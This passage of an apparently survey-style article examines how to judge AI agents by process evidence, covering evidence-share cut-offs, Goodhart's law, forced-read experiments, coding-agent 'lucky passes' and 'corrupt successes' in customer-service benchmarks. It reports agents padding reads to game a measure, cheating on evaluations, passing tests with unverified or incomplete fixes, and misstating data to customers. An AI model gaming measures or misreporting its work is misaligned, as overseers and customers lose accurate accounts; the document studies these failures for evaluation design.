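| A shell command printed the file | The call has the label "command", not "read" | Look for file names in commands and their output | A script can print a file without naming it |
| One search returned fifty matches | It counts as one call | Count the files or lines returned | A broad search can return many matches that the agent ignores |
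| The agent stated a hypothesis and tested it later | The statement comes before the evidence | Apply the ordering rule only to findings | The agent can label every claim a hypothesis |

One large search can replace many file reads, which lowers the evidence share. Suppose one agent runs a single search that returns the relevant line from each of fifty files, and another opens all fifty to find the same lines. If each then makes ten calls to write its report, the first has an evidence share of 1/11, or 9%, and the second has 50/60, or 83%. The second agent saw more of the surrounding code, which matters for some claims, but if the claims concern only those lines, both agents had the evidence they needed.

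When a helper agent is involved, the repair depends on whether the tester is grading the whole system or the agent that wrote the report. The combined log can show that some part of the system read `admin.py`, which may be enough for grading the whole system. It doesn't show that the agent that wrote the report had good grounds, because that agent relied on the helper's description. To grade that agent, the grader also has to check the description against the file.

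The ordering rule can penalise a normal way of doing research. Klahr and Dunbar's 1988 study of scientific reasoning found that some people start from a hypothesis and others from an experiment. Shi and colleagues draw on that study and treat both as legitimate styles. In their data on agents that train small language models, GPT-5.5 stated 43% of its propositions at or before the first experiment that tested them, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 5. An ordering rule that dated each claim from its first mention would therefore fail GPT-5.5 far more often, even if both models tested their ideas equally well.

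Reasoning that is missing from the transcript can also lower a score. One of Shi and colleagues' measures is whether an agent's experiments answer questions it has written down. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 on it, while GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored between 0.42 and 0.51. The researchers warn that a model whose record omits its reasoning will score low, because their system can't distinguish unwritten reasoning from reasoning that never took place. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying agents in companies, avoids the problem by requiring every process check to rest on observable evidence such as retrieved sources, tool calls or changes to the environment. A tester who follows this advice won't fail an agent for unrecorded reasoning, but can't say much about how the agent used the evidence.

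Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests checks based on the outcome, to avoid failing agents that take an unexpected but valid route. For example, a model judge can decide whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. This allows more routes but introduces the judge's own errors.

### Ratios, cut-offs and task types

An agent's evidence share, the fraction of its calls that gather evidence, depends on how many other calls it makes. Suppose two agents gather the same evidence in six calls each. One writes its report in two more calls, so its share is 6/8, or 75%. The other saves its work after every paragraph and uses eight more calls, so its share is 6/14, or 43%. The second agent fails a 60% minimum because it saves more often.

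Dividing the number of faults by the number of actions can also hide a serious fault in a long run. To score cheating on an evaluation, Shi and colleagues instead use 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of times the agent cheats, so a single case halves the score however long the run is. A tester could score unsupported claims the same way.

Most of Shi and colleagues' other measures divide the opportunities an agent took by the opportunities it had. Each experiment, for instance, gives the agent an opportunity to read the result and judge it. In one run the agent did this for 30 of 62 experiments, and extra note-taking would not have changed the figure. If there are fewer than five opportunities, the system reports the counts but leaves them out of the average, and if there are none it gives no score. In the same run, the agent dealt with all three ideas that the evidence contradicted, but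 this did not count toward its average because three cases are too few. The drawback of this approach is that something has to identify the opportunities. Shi and colleagues use a language model for this and for linking statements to actions, and a typical run took 652 model calls.

Testers also have to decide how to score an agent that calls no tools, since its evidence share is 0/0. *Beyond Outcomes* leaves the rate of failed calls blank for such an agent but sets the rate of validation calls to zero. An evidence share of zero makes sense if the task required the agent to look something up, but a blank is fairer if the prompt already contained everything it needed.

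Under a hard cut-off, nearly identical runs can also get different verdicts. If the minimum is 60%, a 12-call run with seven evidence-gathering calls (58%) fails, while one with eight (67%) passes. The run with 67% gets the same verdict as one with 90%. Because calls come in whole numbers, the effective minimum also depends on the length of the run. It is 60% for ten calls, 67% for 12 and 75% for four.

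The exact wording of a cut-off matters too. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found faulty tasks in one of its own benchmarks. The instructions set a score for agents to reach, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models therefore lost marks for following the instructions and did better if they ignored the stated goal. The padded audit has a share of exactly 60%, so it passes under "at least 60%" but fails under "more than 60%".

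Testers can reduce these effects by reporting the share itself or giving partial credit. If they need a yes-or-no decision, they can send borderline runs to a human reviewer, but they then need more cut-offs to define which runs are borderline.

No single minimum share of reads suits every type of task. If a task needs R reads to gather evidence and W other calls, an agent that makes no unnecessary calls has a read share of R/(R + W). For an audit with six reads and two writes, this is 75%. Renaming a function throughout a project might take six reads and 24 edits, for a share of 20%. The agent would have to add 30 unnecessary reads to reach a 60% minimum. If the tester lowered the minimum to 20% to suit this task, an auditor could pass with one read in every five calls.

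*READY or Not* treats process requirements as specific to each workflow. A tester can apply this by setting a separate minimum evidence share for each type of task, based on past runs that went well. But tasks of one type also vary, since a function may appear in three files or three hundred. The past runs also took place before agents had a reason to raise their evidence share. Once the share becomes a requirement, it may no longer be a good guide to the quality of the work.

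### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes this problem. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity" is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (wording repeated in Goodhart 2006). The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, and the standard source is now his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a banking blog, describes how central banks began to set money supply targets in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money with the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had collapsed, and the collapse seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets.

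Radix UK's *Big data* quotes an interview for the book *Tickbox* in which Goodhart said he was better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. The popular version comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It starts with someone who cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and who accepts every case where M is at least some threshold c. A minimum evidence share works the same way, with M as the share and G as the quality of the agent's support for its claims.

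In a **regressional** gap, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so the highest-scoring runs tend to have both high quality and lucky errors. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, a run 20 points above average on the measure will, on average, be only 10 points above average on the goal. Some audits will have very high evidence shares because the agent happened to need few calls to write its report.

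*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a score's errors are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates higher quality, though less reliably. If extreme errors are common enough, quality tends to fall as scores rise among the top-scoring runs. An evidence share can't exceed 100%, which limits its errors, but a raw count of reads has no upper limit. Ranking runs by that count may put agents at the top that got stuck and read the same file hundreds of times.

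**Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary values may not hold for extreme ones. Audits with an evidence share of 60% may be better than those with 30%, but at 95% the agent has almost no calls left to run the tests or correct its report. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation goes beyond the familiar range.

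A **causal** gap can arise when the graded behaviour and the quality it stands for are correlated because they share a cause. A careful agent may read many files and also make sound claims, but forcing a careless agent to read more files won't necessarily make it careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but favouring length will produce longer answers that are no better.

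In the **adversarial** case, the agent has a goal of its own and manipulates the measure to achieve it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. An agent that gains from a high evidence share has the same reason to make reads it doesn't need.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart meant. His law was about attempts to control something, whereas regressional errors appear even if nobody reacts to the measure. In practice, testers who only rank finished transcripts face the regressional and extremal problems. Once they tell agents about the rule or train them on it, they also face the causal and adversarial ones.

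Keeping the rule secret removes the incentive to pad deliberately, but may not prevent padding. If developers select the transcripts with the highest evidence shares and train the next model on them, the selected runs will include some that scored well because of idle reads. The next model may copy the idle reads without learning about the rule. Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem either, since Manheim and Garrabrant expect similar effects from combining several measures.

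## Controlled experiments: making agents read before they answer

To find out whether reading more improves an agent's answers, a tester has to give the same agent the same questions and change only whether it reads. We can show by logic alone that an agent may pass a check without evidence, but not whether more reading would have improved its answers. Finished transcripts can't settle this either. If runs with more reads end in better answers, the reading may have helped, or the agent may have skipped reading on the questions that were hardest for it anyway.

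*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, August 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. It recorded 12,000 runs on multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage. One question asks where Bess Taffel's husband died, so the agent has to find out who he was and then look him up. The experiment used 1,000 questions from each of three public sets based on Wikipedia text (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue).

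The agent could search, read or answer. A search returned the identifiers of five passages with short snippets, and a read returned the full text of one passage. Roh and Han prompted the agent to read at least one passage before answering, unless a snippet contained the exact answer, and limited each run to ten turns. They ran each question once with GPT-4o-mini and three times with GPT-5-mini: at minimal reasoning effort, at medium effort, and at minimal effort under a rule that forced it to read. GPT-5-mini also judged each answer against the reference answer, without seeing the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored 450 of the answers and disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 17.

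### Wrong answers before and after reading

Roh and Han count a wrong answer as a procedural failure (a "discipline failure" in their paper) if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent read nothing;
- a name in its answer appears only in search snippets and never in a passage it read;
- the passages it read contain fewer than 80% of the names in the question.

The choice of an 80% threshold hardly affects the results. When Roh and Han varied it from 60% to 90%, the failure rate of GPT-5-mini at minimal effort stayed between 12.4% and 13.3% on HotpotQA and moved by no more than 0.2 points on the other two sets. But the measure counts only names in the question, and a multi-hop question leaves out the name that the agent has to discover. An agent could score full coverage by reading one article about Bess Taffel, without ever looking up her husband.

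| Procedural failures, share of all questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 12.8% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal effort | 13.3% | 22.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 4.5% | 5.7% | 21.7% |

These add up to 1,725 failures. A grader that requires at least one read would catch the 56.8% in which the agent had read nothing, but miss the other 43.2%. For GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, it would catch only 3.9% of failures.

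An error after reading is a wrong answer from an agent that had read at least one passage supporting the correct answer, though it may have missed a second passage it needed. Of the 3,807 wrong answers in all 12,000 runs, 11.2% to 13.1% counted as both procedural failures and errors after reading, depending on which program identified the names. This range understates the overlap because the MuSiQue data don't mark which passages support the answer, so none of the 2,085 wrong answers from MuSiQue could count as errors after reading. Excluding those answers, the overlap is about 25% to 29%.

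Roh and Han would treat the two kinds of error as one if the overlap reached 60%. The corrected overlap is below that, so their conclusion still holds. Some agents make errors because they look at too little evidence, while others make errors despite having found at least part of the right evidence. Requiring a minimum number of reads can only help with the first problem.

### A gate before the final answer

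Roh and Han force the agent to read with a runtime gate they call Read-Gate. If the agent submits an answer before reading anything, the software rejects the answer with an instruction to read a promising passage first, and the run continues. Unlike training that rewards an agent for searching, the gate changes neither the model nor the search engine.

| GPT-5-mini, minimal effort | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
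|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a read, no gate | 21.8% | 26.4% | 65.5% |
| Runs without a read, with gate | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy of the unread answers | 58.1% | 42.1% | 22.5% |
| Gain on those questions after a forced read | +14.9 | +19.9 | +14.9 |
| Accuracy on all questions, no gate | 79.6% | 64.4% | 34.2% |
| Gain on all questions | +3.2 | +5.3 | +9.4 |

On HotpotQA, Roh and Han compared the 215 questions, out of 1,000, that the agent had first answered without reading. A gain of 14.9 points on those questions adds 3.2 points overall. The same calculation gives 5.2 and 9.2 points for the other two question sets. These figures are close to the measured overall gains, so nearly all of the improvement came from questions that the agent would otherwise have answered without reading.

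The gate accepts any read, so an agent could satisfy it with an irrelevant passage. But in 94% of the forced reads on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent read a passage that supported the correct answer, and in half it read the top search result. The search engine usually put something useful near the top, and the agents had no reason to pick the shortest passage to get past the gate. A required read would probably achieve less with a worse search engine.

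A missing read is weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong. On HotpotQA, more than half of the answers given without a read were correct, so a grader that failed them all would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Roh and Han traced 282 correct answers given without a read on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In 19.5% of them, the answer appeared in the text they counted as a snippet. In 68.4%, the search had found a supporting passage but the snippet did not contain the answer word for word, so the agent may have pieced it together. The remaining 12.1% had no visible connection to the evidence and probably came from the model's memory.

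Roh and Han also examined 980 wrong unread answers and found no trace of the answer in the search results for 58.5% of them. These look like guesses, but that percentage depends on what counts as a snippet. They used the first 300 characters of each passage, whereas the search tool selected the sentences most relevant to the query. By their definition, 23.7% of the wrong answers appeared in a snippet. The share rose to 60.3% when they counted the whole passage.

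A tester who had only the ordinary transcripts would overestimate how much reading helps. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini at minimal effort got 58.1% of the questions right when it answered without reading and, by subtraction, about 85% of the rest. That gap suggests reading adds 27 points, but forcing the agent to read raised accuracy by only 15. On the other two sets, the ordinary transcripts suggest a gain of about 30 points, while forced reading added 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 15 on MuSiQue. The questions the agent chose not to read about were probably harder for it in other ways too.

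Once the gate is on, checking for at least one read gives the grader almost no information, because nearly every run passes. MuSiQue questions need several facts, but the gated agent averaged 1.00 reads per question and still got 56.4% of the questions wrong. Some questions that the agent had answered wrong without reading were still answered wrong after the gate made it read. Among questions where the agent read something both with and without the gate, Roh and Han found no measurable difference in how often it answered wrong.

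### When the agent already reads

At medium effort, GPT-5-mini read more reliably on its own, and the gate stopped helping. On 100 questions from each set, the gate left accuracy unchanged on HotpotQA but lowered it by 7.0 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.0 points on MuSiQue. The 2WikiMultiHopQA loss came from the ten-turn limit, which 35% of runs reached with the gate, compared with 15% without it. Eight correct answers became wrong, and all eight of those runs ended at the limit with a partial answer or none. Since the net loss was seven, the gate can have corrected only one answer.

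Roh and Han argue that the gate helps in proportion to how often the agent fails procedurally. Their figures fit this only loosely. The procedural failure rate was nearly the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA at minimal effort (22.1%) and MuSiQue at medium effort (21.7%), yet the gate produced a 5.3-point gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA and a 4.0-point loss on MuSiQue. With only 100 questions, the loss on MuSiQue may be due to chance. They also tried the gate on open Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in seven tests of 200 questions each. The changes ranged from −2.5 to +6.0 points, and only the largest gain, for the smallest model on MuSiQue, was statistically significant.

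A required read uses a turn even when the agent doesn't need it. Testers who set a minimum number of reads should check how many runs reach the turn limit. Otherwise, the minimum may lower the accuracy of agents that were already careful.

### Instructions, injected text and longer reasoning

The gate gives the agent an instruction to read, more text and more turns, all at once. Roh and Han tested two of these changes separately on all 3,000 questions, using GPT-5-mini at minimal effort.

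| Change in accuracy, in points | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-Gate | +3.2 | +5.3 | +9.4 |
| Stricter prompt, no gate | 0.0 | −2.8 | +3.2 |
| Passage injected without a read | −0.1 | −7.4 | +3.9 |

The stricter prompt dropped the exception for snippets and told the agent not to answer until a read had succeeded. The share of runs without a read fell from 21.8% to 12.4% on HotpotQA, from 26.4% to 20.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 65.5% to 48.1% on MuSiQue. A grader that counts reads would show improvement on all three datasets, but accuracy rose on only one.

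Part of the shortfall arose because agents could ignore the prompt but not the gate. If each extra run with a read had helped as much under the prompt as under the gate, the prompt would have raised accuracy by about 1.4, 1.1 and 2.6 points. The actual gain on MuSiQue was slightly higher than this estimate, so the prompt may have worked about as well as the gate there for each extra run with a read. The fall on 2WikiMultiHopQA needs another explanation, which Roh and Han don't give.

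For the injection test, the software again waited until the agent tried to answer without having read anything. Instead of requiring the agent to read, it added the full text of the top search result to the conversation as a user message. This recovered less than half of the gate's gain on MuSiQue and none of it on HotpotQA, and it made results much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Roh and Han conclude that extra text alone doesn't explain why the gate works.

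Some of the harm came from the odd way the text arrived. On 53 HotpotQA questions, the gated agent was right and the agent with injected text was wrong. In 21 of those, the second agent replied to the text as if it were in a conversation. When asked which of two roller coasters was farther north, for example, it thanked the user for the additional context, offered to re-evaluate and never gave an answer.

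Roh and Han therefore tried a version that presented the passage as the result of a read the agent had never requested. On 500 MuSiQue questions, this fake read raised accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the user message and 8.2 for the gate. They describe injected text as recovering at most about half of the gate's gain, but 5.2 is 63% of 8.2. They favor the explanation that an agent makes better use of a passage it has chosen to read, though they say the controls don't prove it. The gated agent could also choose which passage to read, and in about half of its forced reads it chose something other than the top result, which the injection always supplied. That could account for some of the difference.

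The test bears on how a grader should treat text already in the prompt. Counting that text as evidence is fair to an agent that had no need to open the file, but an agent may use it less well than text it asked for. A log of reads can show this difference, but not if the software logs the fake read as an ordinary call, because a grader then can't tell it apart from a read the agent made.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably lead to more reading. Roh and Han ran Gemini 2.5 Flash without hidden reasoning and then with a budget of 1,024 tokens for it. Hidden reasoning takes place before the visible response and doesn't appear in the transcript. With hidden reasoning, the share of runs in which the agent read nothing rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue, and the agent gave a net 44, 67 and 73 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. For example,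 when asked for the genus of the virus behind a list of symptoms, the agent without hidden reasoning read a passage on yellow fever and correctly answered Flavivirus. With hidden reasoning, it searched once, read nothing and repeated the symptoms without naming a genus.

Runs that stopped reading account for only about half of the answers that turned from right to wrong (41.9% on HotpotQA and 50.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA). Most of the others came from runs with the same number of reads as before, and some of the 2WikiMultiHopQA answers were cut off mid-sentence by the output length limit. In GPT-5-mini, by contrast, more reasoning went with fewer procedural failures. A tester therefore can't treat long reasoning as a sign that the agent checked its facts, and should keep the reasoning setting fixed when comparing read counts.

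All these results come from small, cheap models that answered questions from English Wikipedia, with separate tools for searching and reading. Larger models may skip fewer reads, or may already know more of the answers. The questions also suit search snippets, because one sentence of an encyclopedia article can contain the answer. In a code audit, one line from a search rarely shows whether a whole file is safe. Findings made without reading the file may therefore be wrong more often than trivia answers given without reading the article, but the experiment didn't test this.

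### Opening a file, but not the report

Larger models can also leave the main evidence unopened, even when they read something. A later study, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions on geochemistry and a simulator called PHREEQC to compute the answers. Each simulation produces a report that gives values to as many digits as the answer options. An agent can also have the simulator write chosen values to a second file with more digits.

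In one condition, the tool result contained the report, shortened if it was very long. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. When given the table of contents, the three GPT models often ignored the report and answered from the second file, which Zhang and colleagues call evidence substitution.

| Model | Runs that never opened the report | Change in accuracy with table of contents |
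|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | −11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | −0.5 |

The substitution can lead to a wrong answer even though both files hold the same result. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option, 2.750. GPT-5.2 made this kind of mistake in 26 of the 35 runs where cutting off digits would lead to a wrong option, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35.

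To check that the agents hadn't run worse simulations, the researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls in their logs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had computed the correct value about as often with the table of contents as with the full report. GPT-5.2's loss in the results table was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models, so the researchers also ran a more controlled test. They continued 131 of its runs from the point where the first successful simulation had finished, three times with the full report in the tool result and three times with the table of contents. The agent could read files but not run another simulation. It answered correctly 71.2% of the time with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points that is unlikely to be due to chance.

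A rule requiring at least one read would miss the problem, because GPT-5.2 opened one of its own files in 86.7% of its runs with the table of contents. A coverage rule that requires reading the report would catch the problem, but it would fail an agent that read the second file and rounded correctly, as Sonnet usually did. The second file was valid evidence from the right simulation, but the GPT models used it incorrectly.

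Telling the agents to take their answer from the report, and explaining why, got them to open it in almost every run. With this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the correct value. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly the accuracy it had when the tool result included the report, while GPT-5.1 stayed about five points short. Telling the models to round correctly, without naming a file, didn't help. Both still left the report unopened in about half their runs and cut off digits in most of the cases where it mattered.

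This instruction worked far better than Roh and Han's stricter prompt. It named the exact file and gave a reason, the software repeated it in every tool result, and the models were more capable. The two experiments don't show which of these differences explains the better result.

GPT-5.4's results show most clearly why the transcript is worth checking. Its accuracy was about the same with either form of delivery, so a tester who compared only final answers would have seen no problem. When the instruction named the report, its accuracy rose to 81.6%, about eight points above its average in either condition. With the table of contents, it computed the correct value more often, which hid the accuracy it lost by answering from the wrong file. The study tested one wording of each instruction and left the GPT models at their default reasoning settings.

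### Many searches, few new documents

A high number of searches can be a sign of failure, so simply counting evidence-gathering calls can make a failed run look diligent. In one run, an agent called Tongyi-DR spent 89 rounds looking for an actress who had gone to prison over a play she produced in the early 1970s. It kept issuing generic queries, found none of the documents it needed (12 according to the paper's text, seven according to its figure), and never gave an answer.

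The case comes from an August 2026 study by Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, which followed seven research agents through their searches. After the first few rounds, the agents mostly retrieved documents that they had already seen. The researchers measure this with the novelty of each round:

```
novelty = documents not retrieved in any earlier round
          / all documents retrieved in this round
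```

If a search returns five documents and two of them are new, its novelty is 0.4. A grader can compute novelty from the log without an answer key. Repeated searches lower novelty, whereas they raise an evidence share.

The researchers built a controller that tracks novelty and three other measures: how many parts of the question the agent has covered, how much each query differs from the previous one, and how close the query is to the original question. After each round, the controller lets the agent continue, gives it a new line of enquiry, or makes it stop and answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions, the controller cut searches by 14 per question on average and raised accuracy by about three points. Tongyi-DR's accuracy rose most, from 37.9% to 47.9%, while its searches fell from 78 to 34.

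With the controller, Tongyi-DR found the actress in 13 rounds. In round 6, the controller suggested that she might be Turkish, and the search returned five new documents, none of them relevant. In round 8, it suggested Greece under the military junta, and the search returned five new documents, all about the right person, Tzeni Karezi. Both rounds had a novelty of 1, so the measure can detect when an agent repeats itself but not when its new searches are about the wrong country.

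The study doesn't show that novelty caused the improvement in the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the controller and wrote the new queries, while five of the seven agents used other models, most of them small. Some of those agents' gains may have come from Claude's help. The researchers also tested a controller that used only the two measures based on queries. With it, the seven agents averaged 34.3% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, against 34.5% with the full controller, but they made 42 searches per question instead of 30. On these figures, novelty and coverage mainly reduced the number of searches.

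Soudani and colleagues also describe a question on which the controller made the agent's answer worse. Without the controller, the agent correctly named a short film, *Lipstick*, after 37 rounds. With it, the agent had essentially found the film by round 13 and ran one more search to check that the director had made no other film on the subject. The search returned documents the agent had already seen, and the controller told it to stop. Its final response never named the film, so the judge marked it wrong. A grader that penalises low novelty would have treated that last search as wasted effort.

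## Annotated transcripts: does good process go with good work?

Unlike the experiments in the last section, most research on process uses runs that nobody interfered with. Researchers collect transcripts, label what the agent did and compare the labels with the result. They can study many kinds of work this way, but this method alone can't show that a better process caused a better result.

### Coding runs that pass with a weak process

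Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, collected 2,614 runs in which OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, tried to fix real bugs. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set in which an agent passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. The agent ran on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept the 47 of 60 tasks that had at least five passing runs, which left 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones.

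Their software, AgentLens, gives each step one of four labels:

- **exploration**: reading, searching or listing files;
- **implementation**: editing the source code;
- **verification**: running tests or checking an edit;
- **orchestration**: planning and keeping notes.

AgentLens assigns the labels by fixed rules, based partly on which files the agent has already edited. If the agent opens `db.py` before changing it, the agent is finding out how the code works, so the read counts as exploration. If it opens `db.py` again after an edit, it is probably checking its change, so the read counts as verification. The difference matters for an ordering rule, because the second read can support a claim that the fix is in place but can't have informed the fix.

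The label also depends on the tool, so two agents can re-read the same file for the same reason and get different labels. An agent that prints the edited file with `cat` gets the exploration label no matter when it does this.

To check the labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. They agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.933 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). AgentLens matched 180 of the 192 steps on which the annotators reached consensus. Sahoo and colleagues write that its errors are mostly reads done for verification that it labels as exploration. But in their results, AgentLens missed only one of the 55 verification steps and gave the verification label to nine steps that the annotators had labelled as something else, so it slightly overcounts verification.

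AgentLens then compares each run with a reference graph for its task, built from five other passing runs. It treats two steps as the same if, for example, both read the same function, or if they read overlapping lines of a file. Runs that begin alike share a path through the graph, which branches where they diverge. A run gets up to 100 points:

```
25  coverage of the closest path in the graph
25  coherence: forward progress, few blind retries
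18  share of the path's kinds of step that the run contains
12  similar order of those kinds of step
10  match with the path's individual steps
10  passed the tests
```

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were "Lucky Passes" (fewer than 47 points), 785 were "Solid" and 229 were "Ideal" (at least 70 points).

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a fix in eight steps or fewer and never checked it |
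| Brute force | 42 | Retried or went in circles until something worked |
| Incomplete | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests did not catch |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched at length without focus |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Made a sound fix by another route |

The first kind is closest to a claim without evidence because the agent finishes without testing its fix. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 cases.

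Sahoo and colleagues use "lucky" to mean a low score, and they didn't measure luck directly. On one task from the scikit-learn library, Opus 4.6 produced six minimal, unverified passes. Skill or memory of the published fix explains six such passes better than luck does.

Some of the passes are also doubtful. One task from the Requests library accounts for 16 lucky passes. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex took six steps and wrote a script to reproduce the bug, but never edited the source code. In another, GPT-4.1 read and searched for 34 steps, also without editing it. Either the tests passed on the unrepaired code or the log is missing an edit. A grader who sees a run like this should check the task before drawing conclusions about the agent.

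### Valid but unusual routes

AgentLens penalises a valid but unusual route, because 65 of its 100 points depend on resemblance to earlier solutions. A passing run with perfect coherence gets the other 35 points and needs 12 of those 65 to avoid being labelled lucky. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the Sphinx documentation tool, fixed it and tested the fix in 14 steps. Its approach matched only 11.3% of the reference, so AgentLens gave it 37 points and labelled it lucky.

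Without the 15 divergent but valid runs, the lucky rate falls to 9.4%. Most runs that take unusual routes lose points but don't get the lucky label. About 53% of all passes took an unconventional but orderly path, and AgentLens generally rated these as Solid. The lucky rate also depends on which runs are in the reference graph. It was 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs without runs by the model they were scoring.

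To test whether process goes with outcome, they used a second score, made from similar measures but without the points for passing. They chose its weights on 278 separate runs to predict passing as well as possible. It correctly classified 72.0% of the 1,815 main runs as passes or failures, compared with 62.6% for guessing "pass" every time.

A simpler method, which compared each run with individual passing runs on the same task and used the closest match, did slightly better, at 74.4%. Both methods compare edits as well as reads, so they can partly detect whether the agent changed the right lines. Some of the correlation with passing may therefore come from the fix itself rather than from careful work beforehand.

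Several bad habits were about as common in passes as in failures. Blind retries appeared in 46.0% of passes and 44.9% of failures, and redundant steps in 50.7% and 47.6%. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the slightly higher figures for passes to Ideal runs being longer and more thorough than most failures. Going in circles was more clearly associated with failure, appearing in 33.6% of passes and 44.5% of failures. Among the passes, redundant steps were more than twice as common in Ideal runs (57.2%) as in lucky ones (24.6%), so a grader that deducts points for any redundant step would penalise the best-rated runs more often than the lucky ones.

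The models also rank differently by quality score than by pass rate. Opus 4.6 came third by pass rate (77.3%) but sixth by the quality of its passes. GPT-4o came last by pass rate (34.9%) but third by quality. When it did solve a bug, it usually worked in an orderly way.

### Successes that break the rules

Coding tests don't cover what an agent tells a customer during a task. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied this using τ-bench, where an agent serves airline or shop customers under a written policy. A run succeeds if it meets the benchmark's conditions, such as the right final database entries. Cao et al. call a successful run a "corrupt success" if the agent broke a procedural rule along the way.

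They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, and ran every task four times. GPT-5 then judged each transcript, with the policy and the expected solution to hand. A success counted as clean only if it met all six criteria:

- the agent's actions followed the policy;
- its statements about the policy were accurate;
- it had carried out the actions it claimed;
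- the data it reported matched tool results it had already received;
- it respected the customer's wishes;
- it answered the customer's questions or explained why not.

The fourth criterion strictly checks that evidence came before claims, because it counts only results that arrived before the message. The third applies the same idea to claims of completed work.

| Model and domain | Successes, share of all runs | Clean successes, share of all runs | Corrupt, share of successes |
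|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success but ranked below it when corrupt successes were excluded. The airline ranking did not change, and GPT-5 led in both domains on either measure. Excluding corrupt successes had a larger effect on reliability. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but all four successes were clean on only 24%.

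These figures don't give the share of successes with unsupported claims, because the criteria cover much more than evidence. In the airline domain, violations of the third and fourth criteria made up 24% of GPT-5's violations, 20% of Kimi's and 43% of Mistral's. Most of the other violations concerned the policy, which was already in the agent's prompt. A check for a tool call before each claim would miss an agent misquoting a rule from its prompt, as well as some of Mistral's data errors, where the agent miscalculated a refund.

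Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. This doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, and the judge, GPT-5, was grading its own runs as well as other models'. The next section covers the accuracy of such judges. The six criteria also treat every violation as equally serious, so a misquoted rule with no consequences disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does.

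The comparison of successes with clean successes can't show whether agents that break the rules also fail more often. In retail, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi even though it reported data faithfully in only 59% of its runs, compared with 91% for Kimi. The benchmark mostly rewarded the right final state, which an agent could reach while telling the customer something false.

### How much of a run supports the answer

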